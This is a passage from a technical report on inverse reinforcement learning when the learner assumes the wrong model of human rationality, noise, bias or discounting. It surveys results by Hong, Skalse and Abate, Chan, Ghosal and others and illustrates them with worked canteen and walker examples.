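The assumption fails more often because the reward is ambiguous. If the parameters include the reward of every step, potential shaping changes them without changing the policy. The log-probability is then flat in that direction, so c is 0 and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that exactly one parameter value, the true one, fits the record best under the true behavioural model. They call this assumption rather strong and defend it by saying that ambiguity is a separate subject. The assumption also removes sampling error from the theorem, since a learner with the right model would find the true θ from its record, however short.

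### Bounds for false beliefs and impatience

Two corollaries apply the theorem to particular biases. In both, the demonstrator follows the maximal causal entropy formula but uses wrong assumptions about the environment.

The first covers false beliefs about the dynamics. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that people underestimate the effect of inertia on moving objects and overestimate their control over chance. They model the second bias by raising the true probabilities to a power and rescaling them to add up to 1. With a power of 2, a move that succeeds 70 per cent of the time seems to succeed 84 per cent of the time. Write Δ for the largest gap between the demonstrator's beliefs about any one action and the learner's, added up over all next states. The corollary is

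divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − γ)².

The second covers myopia, the habit of overvaluing the near future. If the learner assumes a discount factor γ and the demonstrator uses γ*, then

divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*)).

(The proofs leave out the entropy bonus in the soft values, so the largest reward should really have the logarithm of the number of actions added to it.)

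These formulas show that the divergence goes to zero as the bias does, but they are far too loose to estimate it. If the walker discounts at 0.94 and the learner assumes 0.95, the second formula gives an upper bound of 40, while the actual divergence at the fork is 0.0008.

### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see how the errors behave. They first built three grid mazes of eight squares by four. In each, an agent tries to reach a goal worth θ, whose true value is 3. On the way it can fall into lava, which traps it with no reward, or stop at a waypoint, which traps it with a reward of 1. Three times in ten it moves in a direction it did not choose. The mazes differ only in where the waypoint lies. The learner assumed a noisily optimal agent with correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.98.

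In one set of runs, the demonstrator underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal when the waypoint was the better choice. In another, it discounted future rewards too steeply and stopped at the waypoint. As Hong and colleagues strengthened either bias, the policy divergence rose, and the error in θ rose less than proportionally to it. The divergence predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. The same underestimate of slipping caused the largest reward error in the maze where it changed the demonstrator's behaviour most.

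Hong and colleagues then tested Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. It assumed that the demonstrators followed a near-optimal policy produced by a reinforcement learning algorithm. Some simulated demonstrators instead misjudged how strongly the side thrusters accelerate the craft, and others had not finished training. They repeated each measurement on ten independent records of 10,000 observations. Small divergences between the assumed and actual policies again went with small errors in the inferred position of the pad.

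For the last experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a version of the game with simpler controls, and trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was off centre. The researchers used this imitation policy as the demonstrator and varied the learner's model from the near-optimal policy, through mixtures of the two, to the imitation policy. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the model got closer to the imitation policy. They found the same pattern when they fixed the model and varied the demonstrator.

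These experiments are good evidence that ordinary biases do not resemble the narrow errors in the instability proof, but weaker evidence for the general claim. The learner was always given the form of the reward and had to find only one number. In the mazes it searched only between 1 and 4, so it could not make the worst kind of mistake, which was to infer that the goal was worth less than the waypoint. Gradually mixing the true policy into the model also guarantees that each step brings the model closer to that policy, and a psychologist who adds one bias to a model and omits another has no such guarantee. The results show no sign of a small divergence leading to a terrible reward, but Hong and colleagues never directly tested log-concavity, which their bound assumes. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound where this assumption fails may get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing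 it.

Other simulations show the same pattern. Skalse and Abate's longer 2024 paper cites a 2021 study in which Lawrence Chan and colleagues tried many models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved.

### A distance between rewards that tracks preferences

Skalse and Abate first object to Hong and colleagues' use of squared distance to compare rewards. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 gives a huge distance from the original, although every policy keeps its rank. Reversing all the signs of a reward with tiny values gives a tiny distance, although it reverses the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate instead use the STARC distance (for "standardised reward comparison"), which Skalse and several co-authors introduced in 2023 and which is computed in three steps.

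1. For each reward, consider all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and keep the smallest, meaning the one whose squared values add up to the least.
2. Divide the result by its length, the square root of that sum, so that it has length 1. A reward that is indifferent between all policies becomes zero in the first step and stays zero.
3. Take the straight-line distance between the two results and halve it.

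The first step removes the differences that do not affect the policy ordering under given dynamics and a given discount factor, and the second removes scale. Each reward is then a direction, and the distance between two rewards is the sine of half the angle between their directions. It is 0 when the rewards order all policies alike and 1 when they order them in exactly opposite ways. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two rewards at right angles are 0.71 apart by Skalse and Abate's formula, although their paper describes 0.5 as nearly orthogonal.

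The canteen has only one state, so the first step is to subtract the average. The diner's true rewards for curry, soup and sandwich, 3, 2 and 0, become 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67, and dividing by their length gives 0.62, 0.15 and −0.77. When the diner took the sandwich on 30 per cent of days because it lay beside the till, the learner inferred a reward at a distance of 0.55 from the true one, an angle of 67 degrees. When the diner took the dishes on 60, 30 and 10 per cent of days, the distance was 0.03, or about 3 degrees. Both inferred rewards had failed the test for a correct policy ordering, but the first was much further from the true reward.

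The STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards also bounds how much true reward a planner can lose by relying on the inferred one. Suppose the planner replaces one policy with another that the inferred reward ranks at least as high. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that the loss of true reward, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. For some such replacement, this fraction is also at least another constant times the distance. The constants depend on the environment but not on the two rewards.

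In the canteen example, a planner using the reward at distance 0.03 can lose 0.16 out of a possible 3 by replacing daily soup with a mixture of curry and sandwich. The reward at distance 0.55 ranks a sandwich every day, worth 0, equal to a mixture of curry on 44 per cent of days and soup on the rest, worth 2.44. A planner using that reward can therefore choose the daily sandwich and lose 2.44, or 81 per cent of the maximum possible loss.

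Skalse and Abate add that any other distance with both guarantees must agree with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC, an older and more widely used distance, has neither guarantee. Two rewards that differ only by S′-redistribution, which doesn't affect the policies, can have an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1.

### Robustness with a tolerance

Skalse and Abate use a distance between rewards to loosen the definition of robustness. For the model f to be ε-robust to misspecification with g, every reward the learner might return must lie within ε of the true one. The other requirements are unchanged, except that a learner with the correct model must now also come within ε. With the STARC distance and ε = 0, this definition matches the earlier one for policy orderings.

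The lemma about equivalent rewards still holds with one change. For the Boltzmann and entropy models, an error is tolerable exactly when the demonstrator acts as the learner would expect someone to act if that person's reward were within ε of the demonstrator's. Apart from shaping, redistribution and scaling, the direction of the standardised reward may therefore turn by at most 2 arcsin ε, or about 11 degrees for ε = 0.1. (The paper's formula omits the halving in step 3, so it gives a limit only about half as large.) The optimality model still fails for every sufficiently small ε.

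This answer is complete but hard to use, because few people can look at a bias and work out which reward it mimics. Skalse and Abate therefore ask a more practical question. If the demonstrator's policy is within δ of the model's prediction for every reward, is the inferred reward always within ε of the true reward?

When the observed policy is within δ of the one the model predicts for the true reward R*, the inferred reward R is guaranteed to be within ε of R* if and only if the model always gives rewards more than ε apart policies more than δ apart. The "if" direction is almost immediate. The model predicts the observed policy for R and a policy within δ of it for R*. The policies for R and R* are therefore within δ of each other, so R and R* cannot be more than ε apart.

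For the other direction, suppose the model predicts policies within δ of each other for two distant rewards, A and B. A demonstrator could behave as the model predicts for every other reward, but follow the policy predicted for B when its reward is A, and the policy predicted for A when its reward is B. This demonstrator is never more than δ away from the model, yet a learner that observes it acting with reward A infers B.

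### Rewards that barely prefer anything

No continuous behavioural model meets the condition for any δ above 0 and any ε below 1. The Boltzmann and entropy models are both continuous, so neither meets it.

Suppose the diner values curry, soup and sandwich at 0.03, 0.02 and 0. With β = 1, she takes them on 33.8, 33.4 and 32.8 per cent of days. A diner with the opposite tastes, −0.03, −0.02 and 0, takes them on 32.9, 33.2 and 33.9 per cent. The two rewards are at the maximum distance of 1, but the behaviour differs by only about one percentage point. Shrinking the rewards further makes the difference arbitrarily small, because both policies approach that of a diner with no preference.

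Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an example with rewards so close to zero is not too worrying by itself, but they show that requiring a minimum size for rewards does not fix the problem. Adding 100 to the value of every dish makes the rewards large (100.03, 100.02 and 100 for one diner, and 99.97, 99.98 and 100 for the other). But adding a constant is a case of potential shaping, so both diners behave exactly as before. The same construction works in any environment and can make the two rewards exactly equal in size.

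Limiting the strength of preferences prevents small errors from moving the inferred reward far. If the better of two dishes is always worth at least 0.5 more than the other and β = 1, the diner takes it at least 62 per cent of the time, so an error of less than 12 percentage points cannot reverse the inferred preference. With more than two options, there must also be an upper limit, because people who nearly always take the best dish reveal almost nothing about the others. For example, a diner who values three dishes at 30, 20 and 0 and one who values them at 30, 0 and 20 both take the first dish, the curry, more than 99.99 per cent of the time, although their rewards are 0.65 apart.

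If the size of the reward after step 1 lies between two fixed positive limits, then for every ε there is some δ at which the Boltzmann model is robust. This is because, after that step, different rewards produce different policies and the set of permitted rewards is closed and bounded, so policies cannot become arbitrarily similar while their rewards stay apart. This argument does not determine the value of δ, and applying the result requires knowing that the limits hold for the person being modelled.

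### One error, two verdicts

The same small error can be harmless or ruinous. Let a person choose between two dishes, and let the learner assume β = 1.

| Predicted choice of the better dish | Actual choice | KL divergence | True gap in value | Inferred gap | Squared error | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 70% | 0.0022 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 52.5% | 49% | 0.0025 | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.020 | 1 |

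The two rows have nearly the same divergence and squared error. The STARC distance separates them completely, because the inferred preference keeps its direction in the first row and reverses in the second. This is consistent with the theorem of Hong and colleagues, whose bound holds for both rows. The bound limits how far the inferred value can move, but a value close to zero can change sign after a small move.

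The harm from the reversal depends on what the planner does next. If it serves one of the same two dishes, the person loses 0.10, a tenth of what was at stake in the first row. The STARC distance doesn't show this because it divides by the strength of preference, so even a nearly indifferent person's loss counts as total. The pessimistic theorem uses this distance, so the losses it describes may be small in absolute terms.

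But a preference can look weak in the record even when the stakes are high. The log odds give only β times the gap in value, so a saver who picks the better of two pension funds 52.5 per cent of the time may be nearly indifferent, or may be unable to tell the funds apart although the difference is worth thousands. Planners also use rewards in situations far from those in which the learner inferred them. Suppose the walker dislikes traffic noise at −0.10 per unit, but the learner infers +0.04. On a road with 50 units of noise, the planner expects a gain of 2 but the walker loses 5, which is more than the far prize is worth.

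Chance alone can also reverse the inferred preference. A person who has a 52.5 per cent chance of choosing the first of two dishes will choose the second more often in about one in five records of 200 choices. A careful learner would report that it cannot tell which dish is better, but the learners in both analyses return a single reward and cannot express that uncertainty.

### How likely the bad cases are

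Hong and colleagues call the demonstrator in their instability theorem adversarial. The demonstrator in Skalse and Abate's proof is adversarial too, behaving exactly as predicted except that the behaviours for two particular rewards are swapped. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their definition is worst-case, so a single pair of confusable rewards is enough for failure even if the learner succeeds with most rewards. They defend this as the right choice for someone who wants to assume nothing about the true reward. Hong and colleagues' bound is an average over records for one true reward and one demonstrator, so the error on an individual record can still be large.

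The first proof is more contrived than the second, because it depends on a quirk that affects exactly the recorded actions. The second proof uses an artificial swap, but the confusion behind it is ordinary, since people who are nearly indifferent behave much like people with the opposite mild preference. The practical importance of the pessimistic theorem depends on how often people are nearly indifferent and how strong their preferences usually are, which neither group measured.

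The sharpest disagreement is over which rewards to consider. Skalse and Abate criticise the assumption of a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems violate, and they call strong log-concavity opaque and mostly unexamined. Their criticism is fair for rewards with a free value at every step, where strong log-concavity must fail, but less fair for a reward of known form with one unknown number. The walker at the fork is an example of the latter, and his case satisfies strong log-concavity over any bounded range of θ after averaging over the states he visits.

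This difference also explains why two results about impatience seem to conflict. In Hong and colleagues' result, the harm from an error in the discount factor vanishes as the error shrinks to zero, whereas Skalse and Abate prove that no such error, however small, is safe when every reward function is possible. Knowing the reward's form rules out the reward functions that make the second result true, provided the true reward has that form.

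Statisticians have found a similar split in Bayesian inference. According to Hong and colleagues, Houman Owhadi and two co-authors showed in 2015 that two nearly identical models can lead to opposite conclusions, and Björn Sprungk showed in 2020 that the inference is stable when the distance between models is measured differently.

### Weighing a reward error by what it costs

A more recent approach keeps the parameters but weighs each error by its consequences. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers demonstrators who maximise reward plus entropy over a fixed number of steps, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It calculates how strongly the optimal policy responds to changing the weights in each direction. This response is the curvature c from the earlier bound, now with a separate value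 for each direction.

Where the curvature is large, a few demonstrations determine the reward precisely, and an error there greatly worsens a planner's performance. Where it is zero, as for potential shaping, no number of demonstrations under the same dynamics reveals anything, and an error does no harm as long as the dynamics stay the same. Under other dynamics, errors in those directions may matter. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the dynamics under which it watches the demonstrator, so that it can learn about the directions it has not yet seen. In random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, rewards inferred from 100 demonstrations under one set of dynamics led to a loss of up to 0.18 in the worst of 1,000 unseen environments. When the learner could spread the 100 demonstrations over ten diverse sets of dynamics, the worst loss was 0.03.

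Villin and colleagues state that their guarantees extend to a misspecified demonstrator, such as one whose noise level the learner gets wrong, with an additional error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality. The walker who goes far 78 per cent of the time instead of 80.9 loses only about 0.003 of reward and entropy combined, so the added error would be a multiple of 0.003. This result is closer in outlook to that of Hong and colleagues, and it requires less because the loss is defined even where the reward is ambiguous. It also measures loss in absolute terms, so the nearly indifferent diners do not weaken the guarantee. The learner must still know the relevant features, and the true reward must be a weighted sum of them. The simulated demonstrators in the main experiments followed the assumed model exactly, so the claim about misspecification rests on the proof.

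## Assuming the wrong amount or kind of noise

A learner that knows the demonstrator's exact policy and puts no limits on the reward can safely assume the wrong β. The mistake multiplies the inferred reward by a constant, which by Skalse and Abate's theorem leaves the ordering of policies unchanged. Real learners have short records, prior knowledge, several kinds of evidence and outside costs to weigh, and each of these makes a wrong β less safe. The theorem also does not cover demonstrators whose errors do not follow the Boltzmann formula.

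### Short records

A learner with little data often works by Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward and revises them after every choice it observes. Suppose a diner picks tea or coffee after lunch, and the learner considers two equally likely rewards, one that values tea 1 more than coffee and one that values coffee 1 more than tea. Each time she picks tea, the odds in favour of the reward that favours tea are multiplied by exp(β), and each time she picks coffee, they are divided by exp(β). Only the difference between the two counts matters, so if she picks tea 11 times and coffee 9 times, the odds are exp(2β) to 1.

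If the learner assumes β = 1, the odds are about 7 to 1. If it assumes β = 5, they are about 22,000 to 1. Both learners favour tea, so the wrong β changes how sure the learner is but not the ranking. Suppose a planner loses 1 unit of reward for bringing the wrong drink and 0.05 for asking the diner what she wants. With odds of 7 to 1, it has a 12 per cent chance of bringing the wrong drink, so guessing loses 0.12 on average and asking is better. With odds of 22,000 to 1, guessing loses far less than 0.05 on average, so the planner never asks.

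The record is strong evidence against β = 5. A person with that β would pick her favourite drink 99.3 per cent of the time, so nine choices of the other drink out of 20 would be nearly impossible under either reward. A learner that only compares the two rewards does not detect this error. If it also estimates β from the record, the best fit is 0.2 and the odds between the rewards fall to 1.5 to 1. β can be estimated here only because both rewards fix the gap at 1, as the choices depend only on β times the gap.

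### Limits on the reward, and outside costs

A learner can make up for a wrong β by rescaling the values it infers, but only if it allows values that large or small. Suppose the diner's values for curry, soup and sandwich are 3, 2 and 0 as before, but she is careful and her β is 5. She takes the curry 99.3 per cent of the time and the soup about once in 150 lunches. A learner that assumes β = 1 needs values of 15, 10 and 0 to explain this. If it only allows values from 0 to 3, its best fit gives the curry 3 and the other two dishes 0. It therefore misses her preference for soup over a stale sandwich, which matters when the curry runs out.

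An outside cost does not scale with the inferred reward either. When the walker had β = 0.5, a learner that assumed β = 1 put the far prize at 2.1 instead of 3. If the far road also has a toll of 1, in the walker's own units, it is worth 2.44 − 1 = 1.44 to him, which still beats the near road's 1. The learner values the far road at 0.72 after the toll, so it sends him down the near road.

The entropy bonus has the same effect when a planner maximises reward plus entropy, because the bonus stays the same size while the inferred reward shrinks. Villin and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the square of the relative error in β, as long as the rescaled reward stays within the range the learner allows. More demonstrations do not remove this loss. At the fork, if the learner assumes β = 1 but the walker has β = 0.5, the planner goes far 67 per cent of the time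 instead of 81 and loses 0.052 in reward and entropy combined. If the walker has β = 0.75, the loss is 0.012.

### Several kinds of evidence

People can show what they want in several ways, some more reliable than others. Suppose the diner prefers tea by 1 but gets her drink from a machine with badly labelled buttons, where her β is only 0.1. She gets tea 52.5 per cent of the time, and in about one in seven records of 25 visits she will get at least 15 coffees. When somebody asks her directly, her β is 10, and she says tea.

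With 15 coffees, 10 teas and one answer, the correct weights are 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for coffee and 10 for tea, so the odds are about 13,000 to 1 in favour of tea. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout gives coffee a weight of 5 and tea a weight of 1, so it infers the opposite preference, with odds of 55 to 1 in favour of coffee.

Unlimited data would correct this mistake, because even the machine gives her tea slightly more often. But it would not help when each kind of evidence concerns a different part of the reward. The parts are then inferred on different scales, as with the lunches and dinners of the diner who chose more carefully in the evening.

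### Simulated irrationality

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied what happens when the learner assumes the wrong kind of error in the demonstrator's behaviour, as well as the wrong amount. They could not make real people irrational in a chosen way and had no independent way to know their rewards, so they simulated demonstrators by changing one part at a time of the equation that defines the value of an action.

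| Irrationality | What the demonstrator does differently |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Averages over next actions, favouring the better ones, instead of taking the maximum |
| Illusion of control | Raises the true probabilities to a power n and rescales them |
| Optimism or pessimism | Overweights good outcomes, or bad ones, by exp(ω × value) |
| Prospect bias | Feels a reward r as log(1 + \|r\|), and multiplies losses by c |
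| Extremal bias | Cares about the peak reward along the way instead of the total |
| Myopic discounting | Uses a smaller discount factor |
| Short horizon | Plans only h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

They first used 20 random environments with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner computed the exact probability of each reward from 3, 15 or 30 observed steps. They scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better. They repeated the test on a five-by-five grid of ice and holes and in a simulated car merging into traffic.

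When the learner knew the exact type and degree of irrationality, it learned more from some irrational demonstrators than from a perfectly rational one. This was true for at least one setting of every type except the prospect bias. With 30 steps, optimism at ω = 3.16 was best, followed by the "illusion of control" at n = 0.1 and then Boltzmann noise at β = 10. Despite its name, the "illusion of control" at n = 0.1 describes someone who thinks all outcomes are nearly equally likely.

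Rational behaviour is often the same under many rewards, while a bias can make behaviour vary with the reward. The merging task had four possible rewards, so a learner with no information has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged almost identically under all four rewards, and the learner's loss was 1.383. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake when the reward put enough weight on speed, and the loss fell to 0.690. Chan and colleagues also proved that in some environments with one state and two actions, Boltzmann behaviour identifies the reward completely and optimal behaviour gives no information about it. The difference is smaller in the fork example, where a perfect walker gave only a lower bound on θ and a noisy one gave its value.

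The learner then assumed that every demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This wrong assumption did much more damage than any difference between the irrationalities themselves, and in some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. Assuming the right type of irrationality but the wrong degree was in many cases much better than assuming Boltzmann noise, and mistaking one form of myopia for another was also better.

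This damage depends partly on the use of log loss as the score and on the choice of β = 10. Log loss has no upper limit, so a confident mistake can produce a very large loss. If the diner who ordered 11 teas actually prefers coffee, the learner that assumed β = 1 has a log loss of 2.1, and the one that assumed β = 5 has a loss of 10. A learner that ignored her choices would have a loss of 0.7. Chan and colleagues did not test whether a Boltzmann learner with a smaller β would have done less damage.

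### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

That question was taken up a year later. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, compared a learner that always assumed β = 1 with one that first estimated β. They used three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, and emergency stops, in which a person watches a robot's planned path and chooses where to halt it. The Boltzmann formula covers all three as choices from different sets. (How well it describes comparisons is a separate subject, which the report reaches later.)

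To estimate β, the researchers told the demonstrator which reward to pursue, collected five pieces of feedback on each of four rewards, and chose the β that made the feedback most probable. The learner then saw five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward. In small grid worlds with 1,000 candidate rewards, the learner using the estimated β did about as well as one that knew the true β. When the simulated demonstrator was very noisy, it did much better than a learner that assumed β = 1.

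Assuming too high a β did more harm than assuming too low a β, and Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when β cannot be estimated. They prove that the probability of a person's mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the diner takes the stale sandwich once, a learner that assumes β = 1 gives this choice a probability of about 4 per cent under her true reward. A learner that assumes β = 5 gives it about 3 in 10 million, so a single mistake nearly rules out her true reward.

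Assuming a low β can mislead the learner even when the person chooses perfectly. They argue that it does no harm in this case because the true reward always fits best, whatever β the learner assumes, but their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. For a diner who always takes the curry, a learner with β = 1 gives her choice a probability of 71 per cent under the true values of 3, 2 and 0, but 91 per cent under values of 3, 0 and 0, so the false reward fits better. Their advice to guess low is still sensible where people make many mistakes, and the simulations support it, but a learner that guesses low can miss real preferences among the options a careful person rarely takes.

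Ghosal and colleagues also gave the simulated demonstrators three of the biases from Chan and colleagues. A Boltzmann learner can treat bias as noise, so fitting β can partly compensate for the bias. Fitting β reduced the regret for myopic demonstrators and for those who cared only about peaks, but not for optimistic ones. Even where it helped, the fitted learner often did much worse than one that modelled the bias correctly.

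A good fit to the behaviour did not guarantee a good estimate of the reward. When the demonstrator was very short-sighted (discount factor 0.1), the best-fitting β was nearly the same for every reward and the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour closely, but the learner did worse than one with the correct model of the bias. The behaviour was about equally close to the model's prediction for every candidate reward, so the learner could not identify the true reward from it.

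β matters again when the learner chooses what to ask. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are the most informative kind of feedback from a reliable person, and comparisons from an unreliable one, even if β is the same for both. Suppose two candidate rewards disagree about only two of ten dishes. A diner who chooses nearly at random from the full menu picks one of those two on about one day in five, while a question about just those two is always relevant.

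In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. A learner that assumed 1 for all three treated the comparisons as noisier than they were and asked for the wrong feedback, so the correct β mattered most for choosing which feedback to request. In another simulation, where 1 was too high for every kind of feedback, the correct β mattered most for interpreting the feedback received.

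Seven people then gave demonstrations and comparisons in the same grid worlds, five of each for each of five rewards. The researchers used four of the rewards to fit β and the fifth to test the result. They deliberately made the controls for the demonstrations slippery. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations, and it helped most when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback. It made little difference for comparisons, where people were already close to optimal. These results agree with the simulations, but the sample is small, and a single β failed because of a difference in difficulty that the researchers had built in.

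The method also requires people to pursue a reward that somebody else has given them as carefully as they pursue their own. Ghosal and colleagues say this may be difficult in some settings. They also warn against treating all human behaviour as Boltzmann-rational with a fitted β, especially where safety is at stake.

Later work covers more kinds of feedback and lets β vary. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models six kinds of feedback as choices from a set, including ratings, corrections and descriptions of good or bad behaviour. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function β(s) that depends on the state. This can describe the diner who is careful at dinner and careless at lunch, but the learner can then no longer tell whether the diner was careless at lunch or had little at stake. Telling these apart requires evidence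 that links the lunches to the dinners, such as a dish on both menus.

### Care that differs by feature

A person can also attend to some aspects of a choice and neglect others. Suppose the stew tastes better by 1 and the salad is healthier by 2, both measured in units of the diner's reward, so she prefers the salad by 1 overall. In the lunch queue her β is 1 for taste but only 0.2 for health. The log odds in favour of the stew are then 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so she takes it 65 per cent of the time, and a learner with a single β infers that she prefers it.

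Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own rationality parameter:

probability of a trajectory ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ ),

where φᵢ is the amount of feature i along the trajectory and θᵢ is how much the person cares about it. The behaviour depends only on the product βᵢθᵢ. If a person carrying a coffee cup passes a laptop at all sorts of distances, the laptop may not matter to them (θᵢ = 0), or they may have been concentrating on the cup (βᵢ = 0). No number of further demonstrations of the same sort can separate these explanations.

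Merker and colleagues therefore have the robot look for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. The robot judges this by comparing the demonstrations with simulated trajectories that either pursue or ignore each feature. After a language model has removed features that are irrelevant to the task, the robot names the neglected feature and requests new demonstrations that take it into account. When it infers the reward, it assumes a high β for that feature in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones.

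In simulations, a robot arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person, and the demonstrator ignored one or two of four features in the first ten demonstrations. In most cases, targeted requests for up to five more demonstrations recovered the reward better than requests about random features. When the neglected feature was height above the table, there was little to gain, because trajectories that were good on the other three features were often good on height too.

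Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the inferred reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature it was unsure about. It fell by 0.018 when the robot simply requested more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. The difference is statistically clear but small. The researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the effect of the request but not the robot's ability to detect which feature to ask about. The purpose of asking is to tell indifference from neglect, but the researchers told participants that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to any of them. The gain also required the robot to know which feature each person had attended to, which it could assume only after naming one.

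### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann formula treats each choice as independent, so a mistake today doesn't make the same mistake more likely tomorrow. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. A Boltzmann model given the reward still predicts route B for the fifth day, whereas most people would expect route A.

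Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the exponential formula to whole policies. Before any observations, each policy π has a probability proportional to exp(βJ(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward, so better policies are more likely. In this model, each person keeps to one policy, so every observed action makes the policies that fit it more probable. Seeing someone take route A on four mornings therefore raises the probability that they take it on the fifth. There are too many policies to calculate this exactly, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network that turns a random vector into a policy. They train the network to produce policies that are both good and varied.

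They tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. The new model predicted them nearly as well as one trained by imitation on a large set of human games, although it had seen only the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. An artificial partner trained with the new model also cooperated better with a simulated human than one trained with the Boltzmann model. Giving that partner a memory of the human's past actions made little difference, which is surprising if adapting to the individual is the new model's main advantage.

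These experiments assume that the reward is known, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave reward inference to future work. A learner that inferred the reward would probably be overconfident. Suppose two rewards rank two routes in opposite ways by 1, β is 1, and a walker takes the same route on ten mornings. If he chooses afresh each morning, the odds in favour of the reward that ranks his route higher are exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1. If he chose once by the Boltzmann formula and has followed habit ever since, the ten mornings count as one choice, and the odds are only 2.7 to 1. There is a 27 per cent chance that he settled on the worse route, and in that case watching him on more mornings would not correct the learner. Skalse and Abate's condition for inferring the right optimal policy would also fail, because his most frequent action would not be the best one. Watching many walkers with the same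 preferences would help, as long as they did not all form the same habit.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

A newcomer to the canteen makes mistakes because she has not yet tried the dishes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a demonstrator who sees the rewards of her own actions and improves over time, while the learner sees only the actions. They consider two descriptions of how she improves.

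One description is that she has "no regret", meaning that the average reward she loses per step, compared with the best fixed behaviour, shrinks to zero. The learner can then find her best action by assuming that it is whatever she did last time. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a planner that follows this rule loses at most 1 more in total than she does when there is one state, and at most 1 more per state when there are several. But no algorithm can guarantee to recover the rest of her reward. If she takes the curry every day, she has no regret whether the curry is the only good dish or all the dishes are equally good.

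In the other description, she follows the Boltzmann formula with her current estimate of the rewards, and this estimate approaches the truth. Here the learner can recover the full reward. It treats her whole record as if one fixed policy had produced it, takes the logarithm of how often she chose each action, and divides by β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if her total error after T steps grows no faster than √T, the learner's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error per step shrinks towards zero.

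The guarantee is weakest for actions the diner rarely takes, because the bound grows as the smallest action probability falls. Suppose she picks at random for 30 lunches and then follows her true values of 3, 2 and 0 with β = 1. On average, the learner's estimates change as follows.

| Lunches observed | Curry minus soup (true value 1) | Soup minus sandwich (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
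| 300 | 0.92 | 1.41 |
| 3,000 | 0.99 | 1.92 |

The early lunches distort the gap between soup and sandwich for much longer. She took about ten sandwiches while exploring but later takes one only about once in 28 lunches, so she needs nearly 300 more lunches to add another ten.

For Boltzmann demonstrators, Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether a learner can reliably find the best action with a bound that does not depend on rare actions. Their result about the full reward already implies a weaker guarantee, since a planner that estimates each action's value to within ε picks an action at most 2ε worse than the best.

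The results are proofs that assume the learner knows β and the demonstrator's estimates converge to the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that the second assumption is unrealistic for people of limited rationality. If the diner dislikes her first bowl of soup because the cook was ill that day, and never revises her opinion, the learner will accurately infer that mistaken opinion and give her no soup.

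## Assuming the wrong discount factor

Suppose the walker at the fork is impatient, with γ = 0.7 instead of 0.95. The far prize is still worth 3 to him on arrival, but from the fork it is worth only 0.7⁴ × 3 = 0.72, so he takes the near road. A learner that assumes an optimal walker with γ = 0.95 concludes that 0.8145 × θ is at most 1, so θ is at most 1.23.

If the walker is Boltzmann-rational, the learner has enough information to reach a single estimate, but that estimate is also wrong. The learner infers from the log odds what the far road is worth to the walker, then divides this by its own discount, 0.8145, instead of his. With β = 1, the results are as follows.

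| Walker's γ | Takes the far road | Inferred θ (true value 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 81% | 3.00 |
| 0.94 | 79% | 2.88 |
| 0.9 | 72% | 2.42 |
| 0.8 | 56% | 1.51 |
| 0.7 | 43% | 0.88 |

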